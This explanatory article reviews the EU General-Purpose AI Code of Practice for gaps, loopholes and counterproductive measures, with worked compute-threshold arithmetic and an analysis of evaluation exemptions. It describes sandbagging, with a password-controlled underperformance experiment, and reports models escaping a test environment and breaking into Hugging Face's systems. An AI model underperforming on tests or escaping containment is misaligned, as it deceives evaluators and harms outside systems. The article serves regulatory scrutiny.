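# Expert review of AI codes of practice for gaps, loopholes and measures that backfire

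## The EU code for general-purpose AI and the three kinds of flaw

A code of practice for artificial intelligence is a written set of steps that companies agree to follow to meet a broader legal duty. For example, a law may require a developer to mitigate risks, and the code specifies which tests, documents and deadlines meet that requirement. Expert reviewers read a code as an opponent would, before or after its adoption, looking for places where a company could follow the text and leave the public no safer, or less safe than before. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published on 10 July 2025 after three drafts.

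### Between a law and a technical standard

The Code is based on the EU AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's duties are general, which suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can amend a law but leaves companies unsure exactly what they must do. Harmonised standards are more detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write by consensus. A company that follows a published harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

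Codes of practice fill the gap between the two. When the Code for general-purpose models took effect, nothing else filled that gap, because no harmonised standard existed and the Commission had not asked for one. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed them and ran the process.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

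A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a well-known chatbot, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Its provider is the company or person that develops the model, or pays someone else to, and places it on the market under its own name.

Article 53 of the Act requires every such provider to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give useful information to the "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

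The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk from the most capable models, and Article 55 places extra duties on the providers of those models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but the provider may contest this.

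*Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's longest part hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes a statement about that threshold by the experts who drafted the chapter. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, speed up challenges to the presumption, or consider capabilities as well as computing power. If the Commission does nothing, a text written for a dozen large laboratories will end up governing companies it was not designed for.

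Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes of practice, providers take part, and academics, civil society groups and other experts may support the work. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must then assess whether the finished code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. Their assessments, published on 1 August 2025, found that the Code does.

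The Commission could previously also give a code "general validity" throughout the Union, which might have closed off other ways of showing compliance, even for companies that never signed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this power when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The regulation did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the 10^25 threshold.

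### The three chapters

The Code has three chapters, written by separate teams. Each chapter consists of commitments, which are broad promises, and measures, which are the specific actions that fulfil them. A provider that agrees to follow the Code is called a signatory.

The Transparency chapter helps signatories meet the documentation duties in Article 53 and contains one commitment. Signatories fill in a standard form covering details such as the model's design, training data and energy use, and keep it up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model's release and normally answer a downstream company's request within 14 days.

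The Copyright chapter also has one commitment, to write and apply a copyright policy. Signatories promise that their web crawlers will collect only material they can lawfully access, will not bypass paywalls, and will obey machine-readable refusals such as robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. They also promise to reduce the risk that the model reproduces protected works, and to give rights holders an address for complaints. Both chapters are open to all general-purpose AI providers.

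The Code does not cover the remaining duty in Article 53, which is to publish a summary of training content. The Commission wrote a separate template for that summary, which every provider must complete whether or not it has signed the Code.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers bound by Article 55. It is by far the longest chapter, with ten commitments, and most of the arguments about flaws concern it. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that explains how the company will find, measure and limit systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them through evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for this decision, but they must include measurable risk tiers and a safety margin. If the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess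 the model again before going ahead. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release, names the people responsible for each part of the work, and reports serious incidents.

### What a signature gives a provider

Signing is voluntary, and the legal benefit is smaller than people often suppose. The Code's first objective, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, recognises that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory can point to the Code as its way of complying, but the AI Office still judges each case on its facts. The law firm UGGC Avocats said in *AI Act* that adherence should bring a "presumption of compliance", but that is the effect of a harmonised standard, not of the Code.

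Signing the Code brings mostly practical benefits. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. The Commission has also said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and can expect more requests for information. Both groups have the same legal duties, because the Code creates no binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

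A signatory that follows a defective measure exactly may still be in breach of the Act, so in principle the Act still covers what the Code misses. But a regulator that mainly checks adherence to the Code will tend to find a company compliant when it has done what the measure says, so a defect in the measure carries over into enforcement.

### Who signed, and when enforcement began

Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. By September 2026 the Commission's list was shorter, with 21 full signatories. The Commission lists Elon Musk's company xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

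Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Reports that Meta had joined an EU code, such as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* (July 2026, in Croatian), are about a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for most of them, as Verdict reported in *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

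The AI Office used its new powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, says supervision before that date was very cooperative.

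### Gap, loophole and counterproductive measure

One invented rule can illustrate all three ways the wording of a code can fail. Suppose a code included the rule "A provider must publish a full description of every serious security flaw in a released model within five days of confirming it."

A **gap** is something that a code should cover, given its purpose, but does not. Under the invented rule, a company that finds a serious flaw in a powerful model it uses only in-house does not have to tell anyone, because the rule covers only released models.

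A **loophole** is wording that lets a provider comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a company that has to publish only flaws it has formally confirmed can avoid publishing by keeping every investigation open.

A **counterproductive measure** increases the risk it was meant to reduce, or causes a comparable harm, when a provider follows it or a regulator enforces it as written. For example, a company that promptly follows a disclosure rule may give attackers working instructions before its engineers have a fix.

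The three kinds of flaw differ in whose conduct causes the harm. A gap allows harm even when every company acts in good faith, while a loophole causes harm only if a company chooses to use it. Under a counterproductive measure, the most conscientious company does the most harm, so a reviewer who thinks only about cheating can easily miss this kind of flaw.

Changing the code to fix one flaw can also worsen another. Deleting the word "released" closes the gap, but the company must then publish flaws in its internal models too, which shows any attacker who has stolen one how to exploit it. Starting the deadline when the company suspects a flaw, instead of when it confirms one, closes the loophole but brings publication forward, when a repair is even less likely to be ready. Moving publication to the day after the repair removes the danger to users but creates a new loophole for companies that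 are slow to repair. A reviewer who proposes new wording for one flaw therefore has to check how it affects the other two.

Some complaints about a code fall outside all three categories. A company that confirms a flaw and stays silent has broken the rule, and better wording would not have stopped it. A deliberate exemption is a gap only if the code's purpose called for coverage. Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter, on protecting models from theft, exempts any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption has a sensible rationale, since a thief gains little from a model weaker than a free one. Whether it leaves a gap depends on how a company compares capabilities, because a model can be worse than a public one overall but better at something dangerous.

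Other omissions come from the Act itself. The Code is a way of complying with Articles 53 and 55, so its drafters had no authority to add duties that those articles do not contain. In their statement, the chairs wrote that legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. Another omission surfaced in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that enforcement over the breach is uncertain because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Reviewers should raise such omissions with legislators, because redrafting the Code cannot fix them.

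### Why the wording carries so much weight

The Safety and Security chapter is intended for perhaps 5 to 15 companies, so one company's reading of one measure can determine how a large share of the world's most capable models gets tested. General guidance, such as advice to small businesses on handling customer data, goes to thousands of readers who mostly want to know what the authorities expect. If a sentence in it is vague, some readers will do too much and some too little, and the errors partly cancel out. The chapter has too few readers to rely on this, and each company can pay lawyers to look for the reading that costs least to follow. The companies also know the text well, because the AI Office invited providers to dedicated workshops with the drafters, while other participants met the drafters mainly in large plenary sessions.

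Under Recital 9 of the chapter, signatories should read every commitment and measure in the light of the objective "to assess and mitigate systemic risks", which rules out many literal readings that would defeat that purpose. This is a useful defence against loopholes, but it does much less about gaps, because a purpose can broaden a measure only so far and cannot add one that nobody wrote. It also takes away some of the certainty signatories signed up for, because a company that did exactly what the words required may learn later that the purpose required more.

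Precise wording may matter less when so few companies are involved. The AI Office knows them all, can ask what a company meant, and chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their application of the Code consistent. Such conversations probably settled many doubts during the year without enforcement, but they depend on the Office having enough expert staff to notice when a company's interpretation has drifted from the Code's purpose. The chairs wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit; according to the report that Uuk summarises, it had about 40 in the autumn of 2026.

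Even a short passage of the Code can take a lot of work to interpret. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk, and its Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define and allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sought to establish how to interpret the commitment. Until then, signatories had to work this out for themselves. The paper considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the terms, then compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist for that measure.

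## Loopholes that let a provider comply without reducing risk

A company that wants to follow the Code as cheaply as possible needs to interpret it in ways that would survive a challenge from the AI Office. Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its intent, which puts it between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) works out what avoision of the EU AI Act could look like. The researchers searched the Act's text for weak points, much as a red team in computer security attacks a system to find its flaws before a real attacker does.

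### Three tests and three targets

Yew and colleagues included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran contrary to its intent, and was economically rational, for example because it lowered the cost of compliance. The first condition excludes plain rule-breaking, and the third excludes readings of the Act that no company would bother to use.

The test of intent is the hardest to apply because the Act's stated aims are both to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to promote innovation. A company that builds a small, cheap model instead of a large one may be avoiding the rules for large models, or doing what the legislators hoped for. Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes sometimes produce socially useful innovation and that courts may rule out some of the strategies they describe.

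Providers have an economic incentive to comply on paper without reducing risk. By some estimates, compliance with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI products and add up to 17% to development costs. Openly ignoring the Act could cost far more, since the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

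The strategies target the Act's scope, exemptions and categories. A company that targets the scope tries to stay outside the law altogether. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. An AI company might run its model outside the EU, have a person there turn the output into a decision, and argue that only a human decision reached EU users.

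A company can also accept that the law applies but claim an exemption. International whaling rules allowed hunting for scientific research, and Japan used that exemption to kill about 330 whales a year.

Finally, a company can accept regulation but arrange to fall into a category with lighter requirements. Chrysler designed a small 2001 vehicle to be classed as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less burdensome for light trucks than for passenger cars.

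The category boundary that matters most to providers of general-purpose AI is the systemic-risk threshold, because none of the Safety and Security chapter applies below it.

### Staying below the compute threshold

A provider can avoid the presumption of systemic risk by training a model with fewer than 10^25 operations. Small models increasingly match larger ones, and a provider can speed this up with distillation, training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent". The student gains much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computing.

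Suppose a company trains a parent model with 4×10^25 operations and uses it to produce a student model trained with 5×10^24. The two runs total 4.5×10^25 operations, more than four times the 10^25 threshold, but the student's own run is only half the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) set out which operations the company has to count. They do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

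As a general rule, a provider counts all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. An annex adds specific cases:

- Computing used to train a parent model for distillation does not count.
- Computing used to generate synthetic training data counts, including data the company later discards, unless the data is publicly accessible.
- If the new model reuses the weights of an existing one (the numbers a model learns in training), the computing that produced those weights counts.

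The total therefore depends on how the company makes the student. Suppose the parent has a trillion weights, the student has 100 billion, and each model uses all its weights on every token (a word or piece of a word). The Commission's rule of thumb for training is six operations per weight per token. Running a model without training it takes about a third of that, or two operations per weight per token, so each token the parent reads or writes takes 2×10^12 operations.

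| How the company makes the student | Operations that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it from scratch, mostly on ordinary text, and includes the best 100 billion of a trillion tokens written by the parent | Student's training (5×10^24) and the parent's writing (2×10^24) | 7×10^24 |
| Does the same, but publishes everything the parent wrote | Student's training only | 5×10^24 |
| Trains it from scratch to copy the parent's predictions on every token of its training text | Student's training and the parent's reading of about 8.3 trillion tokens (1.7×10^25) | 2.2×10^25 |
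| Starts from a trimmed copy of the parent's weights | Student's training and the parent's training (4×10^25) | 4.5×10^25 |

The first two methods keep the student below the threshold, and the last two do not. The third row applies the general rule, because the annex does not mention a parent that reads text alongside its student. The annex excludes only the computing that trained the parent, so the computing used to run the parent should count. By this arithmetic, a company can use the loophole if it trains its student from scratch and uses the parent sparingly. A company willing to publish the parent's output could go further, using 2×10^25 operations to generate text and counting none of them, though competitors could train on the same text.

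The Commission said it excluded public synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. It gave no specific reason for excluding the parent model's training. A likely reason is that many companies distil models they did not build and cannot know how much computing went into them.

In another passage of the guidelines, however, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider as part of the same model. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the student is a later stage of the parent, it is legally the same model and has the parent's systemic-risk status, regardless of its own computing total. The company would reply that a student trained from scratch on trillions of tokens has had a large pre-training run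 of its own. The guidelines do not settle the point, and lawyers have read them differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the original model's computing counts towards a distilled model's total, but it was discussing the lower threshold, 10^23 operations, that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

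A model that stays under 10^25 can still face the heavier duties, because under the Act a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however little computing it used. For now, only the computing thresholds oblige a provider to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to notice a capable student model by itself or through an alert from its scientific panel. If it then designates the model as equivalent to the most advanced ones, the heavier duties begin only when it informs the provider. The loophole may therefore give a provider months on the market without those duties, but not a permanent exemption.

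#### When another company changes the model

If a second company further trains a parent model's weights, the European Commission considers it a provider in its own right only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission suggests counting a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a parent trained with 4×10^25 operations, that cutoff is about 1.3×10^25. A company could therefore use more computing to modify the model than the threshold at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the test would still not make it a provider.

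If the company doesn't know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of the general threshold, or 3.3×10^24 operations. A modification using 5×10^24 operations then makes the company a provider with systemic-risk duties if the original model's total is unknown, but not if the total is known. The company therefore has a reason to find out the total, or to estimate it on the high side.

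The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the limit is high so that the vast majority of developers can innovate. The guidelines add that few modifications were likely to reach it at the time and that the test could change.

#### Measuring less exactly

Providers may estimate their computing by any method, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly reports 9.9×10^24 may have used almost 1.3×10^25. The margin exists because providers often have to estimate before training ends. It matters only near the threshold and would not change the result in either of the table's first two rows.

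Yew and colleagues also suggested that a company could spread training over many devices or organisations, so that nobody can measure the total and the company has an excuse for not knowing that it passed the threshold. The guidelines, published shortly after their paper, weaken that excuse by requiring providers to estimate the total before the large training run starts, monitor it afterwards and document their assumptions.

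Distillation is common, and Yew and colleagues point to distilled models that perform nearly as well as much larger ones. Nobody has documented a company using distillation to escape the threshold. That motive would be hard to prove even where it existed, because the lower cost of running a small model is reason enough to build one.

### Choosing favourable benchmarks

A provider above the threshold can still argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and benchmark scores are part of the evidence it submits. The provider could run many tests and present those that make the model look ordinary, a practice called "benchmark shopping". Yew and colleagues compare it with "fairwashing". Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program can search systematically for a measure of fairness that justifies a given decision, even one many people would call unfair. A company could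 search in the same way for capability tests on which its model scores poorly.

Benchmark shopping should not work well against the Commission. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission also weighs how far the model exceeds the threshold, and it can reverse its decision if the provider's information proves substantially incomplete or misleading. The provider would usually have published its best scores in its marketing, too, and would find it hard to explain why it submitted modest ones. Benchmark shopping at this stage remains a hypothesis, but it is a more serious possibility inside the Code, where the provider often judges its own test results.

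### Underperforming on purpose

Developers can also tune a model to do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment that Yew and colleagues cite, van der Weij and colleagues fine-tuned language models so that a password in the prompt controlled their scores on a benchmark. Volkswagen similarly installed devices in cars that reduced emissions during official tests.

The experiment shows that sandbagging is technically possible, but a signatory that did it would probably fail the lawfulness test, so deliberate sandbagging is better classed as evasion than as a loophole. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's full abilities and to minimise "the risk of under-elicitation". Hiding abilities behind a password would breach that commitment, and misleading the Commission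 about the results can lead to a fine.

Half-hearted testing is harder to detect because signatories decide how capable an attacker to test for. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires them to match the skills of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", but they write the scenarios themselves. A company that assumes an unskilled attacker who gives up quickly can stop testing just as early. If its model hasn't helped with an attack by then, the company can truthfully report a low score. The requirement for state-of-the-art methods limits this, but the AI Office would need enough technical knowledge to judge what a more determined tester would have found. No public case shows a provider doing this to satisfy the Code.

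### Using the open-source and research exemptions in name only

The open-source exemption lifts the documentation duties and frees a provider based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The Act's legislators expected openly shared models to contribute to research and growth in exchange. Yew and colleagues noted that the Act does not define a free and open-source licence, and described "open-washing", in which a company claims to be open while withholding components or documentation, or attaching restrictive terms. They also imagined a company releasing a model that costs too much for almost anyone else to run.

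Open-washing was a known practice before the Act applied, unlike most of the strategies in the taxonomy. It became less useful as a loophole in July 2025, when the European Commission set conditions for the open-source exemption. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence once the number of users passes a certain level. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, hosts it only on a site that carries paid advertising, or collects personal data in return for access, unless the data is strictly for security.

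The exemption's conditions still leave loopholes. A provider may sell a premium version alongside the free one, so it can publish a basic model and reserve the advanced features for paying customers. It may also impose proportionate safety restrictions on use, and the conditions do not address the cost of running the model. The benefit to providers is modest, however, because the exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary and does not apply to models with systemic risk.

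The licence exemption is more useful to a company that also uses distillation. If the student in the worked example stays below the threshold and the company publishes it under a qualifying licence, the company owes only a copyright policy and a training summary for it. If the company released the parent instead, it would owe the full set of duties, including risk assessment, security and incident reporting.

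The AI Act exempts a model entirely if its developer built it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The wording does not clearly exclude commercial research. Yew and colleagues describe how companies could label market-oriented work as research, keep the results to themselves, and later let data or models leak into commercial products. Researchers have documented research-only datasets being used commercially, a practice known as "data laundering", but the use of the Act's exemption in this way is still a hypothesis.

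The Commission has narrowed this loophole for general-purpose models by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that uses a model only to help its scientists can argue that neither condition applies. That argument is harder to make if the model also writes software that customers use, but the Commission's guidelines do not define "essential".

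### When a provider may skip external evaluators

In most cases, a signatory has to let independent outsiders evaluate its model, as well as testing it in-house. This is one of the few outside checks on the company's judgement, so an adversary would look closely at the two exceptions in Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's chapter.

#### Finding no qualified evaluator

A signatory may go ahead without external evaluators if it fails to find "adequately qualified" ones "despite using early search efforts". The example given of such efforts is a public call open for 20 business days.

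A company that doesn't want to find a suitable applicant could still meet this condition. It could announce a call in a busy month, offer little money, demand broad confidentiality terms, and reject the applicants as insufficiently expert or secure. The company judges their qualifications itself. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, but it again applies its own criteria. The Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office before release, must explain how the company met the condition.

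Stricter rules on independence can make the exception easier to use. The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. If a signatory takes this to exclude any organisation that earns much of its income from the signatory's contracts, some of the most experienced evaluators become ineligible, and its search for an evaluator is more likely to fail.

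The drafters did not explain this exception in the chapter. The likely reason is that the market for external evaluators was still developing and their methods could be inconsistent, as the Commission noted in guidelines published eight days later. Without some exception, a shortage of evaluators could have kept a model off the market through no fault of its provider.

That reason is weaker now. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office invited 20 organisations to a workshop in July 2026, choosing them partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks. Experts from 19 of them attended. The AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, and in October it published a report with its current views, which may change.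 A company that rejected an evaluator with a high score would have trouble defending its decision. Scores would also help with the independence problem, since they could distinguish an evaluator with some commercial ties from one under a company's control.

#### Being "similarly safe" to an earlier model

A signatory may also skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise and know of no other difference that could materially increase it. Small capability gains do not disqualify the model if they cause "no material increase in the systemic risk".

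The reference model should be one that the company has already assessed in full and reported to the AI Office. But a model also qualifies if it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company may therefore compare a new model with one that nobody assessed under the Code. The chapter lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models of that time, and all three predate the Code. This loophole has narrowed as flagship models have improved, but a company can still use it for cheaper models that match the leading ones of mid-2025.

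A determined company could gain more from a chain of comparisons. Suppose it has a fully assessed model that scores 40 on a benchmark, and it treats a gain of two points as minor. It compares the next model, which scores 42, with the first and skips external evaluation. The second model has completed the company's assessment process, using an exception the process allows, so the company can argue that the second model may serve as the reference for a third model scoring 44. After ten such releases the score is 60, and no outsider has tested any model since the first. Each step complies with the wording, because the appendix compares a model with its immediate reference and not with the last model that outsiders tested. Requiring the latter comparison would close this loophole.

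A company can also choose easy benchmarks, on which both models score close to 100% and look equal even when one is much more capable. Because the chapter's comparisons are between single versions of models, a company might compare a heavily restricted version of the new model with a freer version of the old one. The chapter offers some protection by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty, and a justification of the comparison in the company's Model Report.

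A provider whose model qualifies as similarly safe is exempt not only from external evaluation but also from giving outside researchers access after release, updating its Model Report every six months, and publishing a summary of the report. The access and evaluation exemptions apply risk by risk, while the six-monthly update can be skipped only if the model passes the comparison for every risk the provider has identified. A single favourable comparison can therefore remove several checks that might have shown it was wrong. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

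The drafters give their general reason for this exemption in Recital 3, on proportionality, where they write that signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Developers release many slightly different versions of a model, and under the chapter at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Repeating every evaluation for each small change would occupy scarce evaluators with models that pose no new danger. This reasoning is sound for updates that really are minor, but it relies on the company to judge that correctly, and an external evaluator is best placed to correct a wrong judgment. The exemption may also leave some riskier releases less tested than safer ones.

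### Setting one's own risk thresholds

Each signatory sets its own risk tiers, which are levels of capability that mark increasing danger. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be "appropriate" and to include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". The safety margin must also be "appropriate".

An adversary would first exploit the company's freedom to set its own risk tiers. A company might set its top tier for cyberattacks at a model that breaks into a well-defended test network in half of its attempts. If its next model succeeds in 45%, the model stays below the tier and can go ahead with a safety margin of three percentage points, but not with a margin of ten. If the following model succeeds in 60%, the company can add a new top tier at 80% and still have a tier that the model has not reached. The company must describe the safeguards that each tier requires,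 but it also chooses those safeguards.

The word "appropriate" gives less protection than it seems to. The glossary defines it partly by best practice, which it defines as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". There are so few such providers that a lenient threshold can become accepted practice because the companies that benefit from it have all adopted it. But the glossary also refers to the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice and includes relevant research, so a regulator could hold companies to a higher standard than the one they have adopted.

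Other parts of the chapter make a sudden change of threshold visible to the AI Office, though they don't prevent it. A signatory has to justify its tiers in its Safety and Security Framework, estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and record how and why it changes the Framework. It has to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days.

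The drafters left the numbers open because the science had not established them. Recital 6 says that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge" and that the chapter should encourage providers to improve them. A fixed threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, for instance, would have tied every company to the tests available in 2025. The chapter's drafters also wrote that they had to make difficult trade-offs and deal with legal constraints, but they did not say which trade-offs produced Measure 4.1.

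Provider-set thresholds are the only loophole in the final chapter that does not depend on unusual conduct, because every signatory has to write its own. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argued that after a year of application, providers' own criteria still partly define compliance and even the word "frontier". She pointed out that providers take a position when they decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies which to make.

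A "marginal-risk" clause lets a company relax a risk threshold when rival models already offer the same dangerous capability. If every company relies on its rivals' releases, standards can fall together without anyone deciding to lower them. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures. The warning suggests that the Office regards this as a current problem, but it does not show that any company has released a model under such a clause.

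### What outsiders can see

Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote, so they argued largely from precedents in other fields. The Code's disclosure rules still make evidence hard to collect. A company that relies on the similarly-safe exception explains why to the AI Office, but the exception removes its duty to publish a summary. Journalists and academics can therefore see that a model was released without a published external evaluation, but often cannot tell whether the company used an exception, broke its promise or kept the results confidential.

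The AI Office is better placed to find out. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Office sent two groups of formal requests for information in late August 2026, its first under the Act. One group went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. This second group concerns a possible failure to do what the Act plainly requires, not the use of a loophole. Replies to the first group could show whether signatories have used the exceptions in Appendix 3.5, but the Commission has not named the recipients, and a request for information is a preliminary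 step, not a finding of breach.

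## Gaps in what a code covers

A reviewer can find a loophole by reading a measure closely, but a gap has no wording to examine, so the reviewer has to compare the code with what companies already do, which tests exist, how newer AI systems behave, or a list of what good regulation should contain. Each comparison turns up different omissions and misses others.

### What companies already do

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with the safety work that leading developers had already described publicly. For each measure in the draft's Safety and Security section, which then had 16 commitments, it collects relevant passages from the documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These documents include the companies' safety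 frameworks and model cards (published reports on a model's abilities and tests).

Stelling and colleagues found passages from at least five companies for most measures. This is good evidence against a company's claim that a measure is unworkable. It is weaker evidence of what companies do, because a company can publish a commitment and not keep it, and Stelling and colleagues did not assess compliance. With more than a dozen companies in total, more than half may also have published nothing on a given measure.

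The researchers started from the draft and looked for company practices that matched it. This method can reveal measures that no company follows, but not practices that the draft left out. To find those omissions, a reviewer has to start from what companies do and check whether the code requires it.

Automated AI research is one gap that the reverse comparison reveals. Some people who study AI risk fear that models able to design their own successors could advance faster than humans can understand or control them. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that leading developers have written thresholds for this ability into their own safety policies. One threshold is reached when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

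The final Code treats the ability to automate research only as a "source" of systemic risk, which signatories consider when they analyse other risks. Signatories must set capability tiers for four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They need not set tiers for automated research, so some companies' own policies are more specific than the Code on this point.

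This comparison cannot find anything that every company neglects. A code that drafters built entirely from existing practice would pass it perfectly.

### Which tests exist

A code can name a risk that nobody knows how to measure well. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which may show little if the available tests are poor.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked in *Bench-2-CoP* how well popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover the Code's risks. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that those companies used, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether newer tests covered the risks better. Together, the six contain 194,955 questions.

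The researchers sorted the questions using the Code's lists of 13 capabilities (what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack) and nine propensities (how it tends to behave, such as making things up). Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three language models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers used it to label the whole set. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

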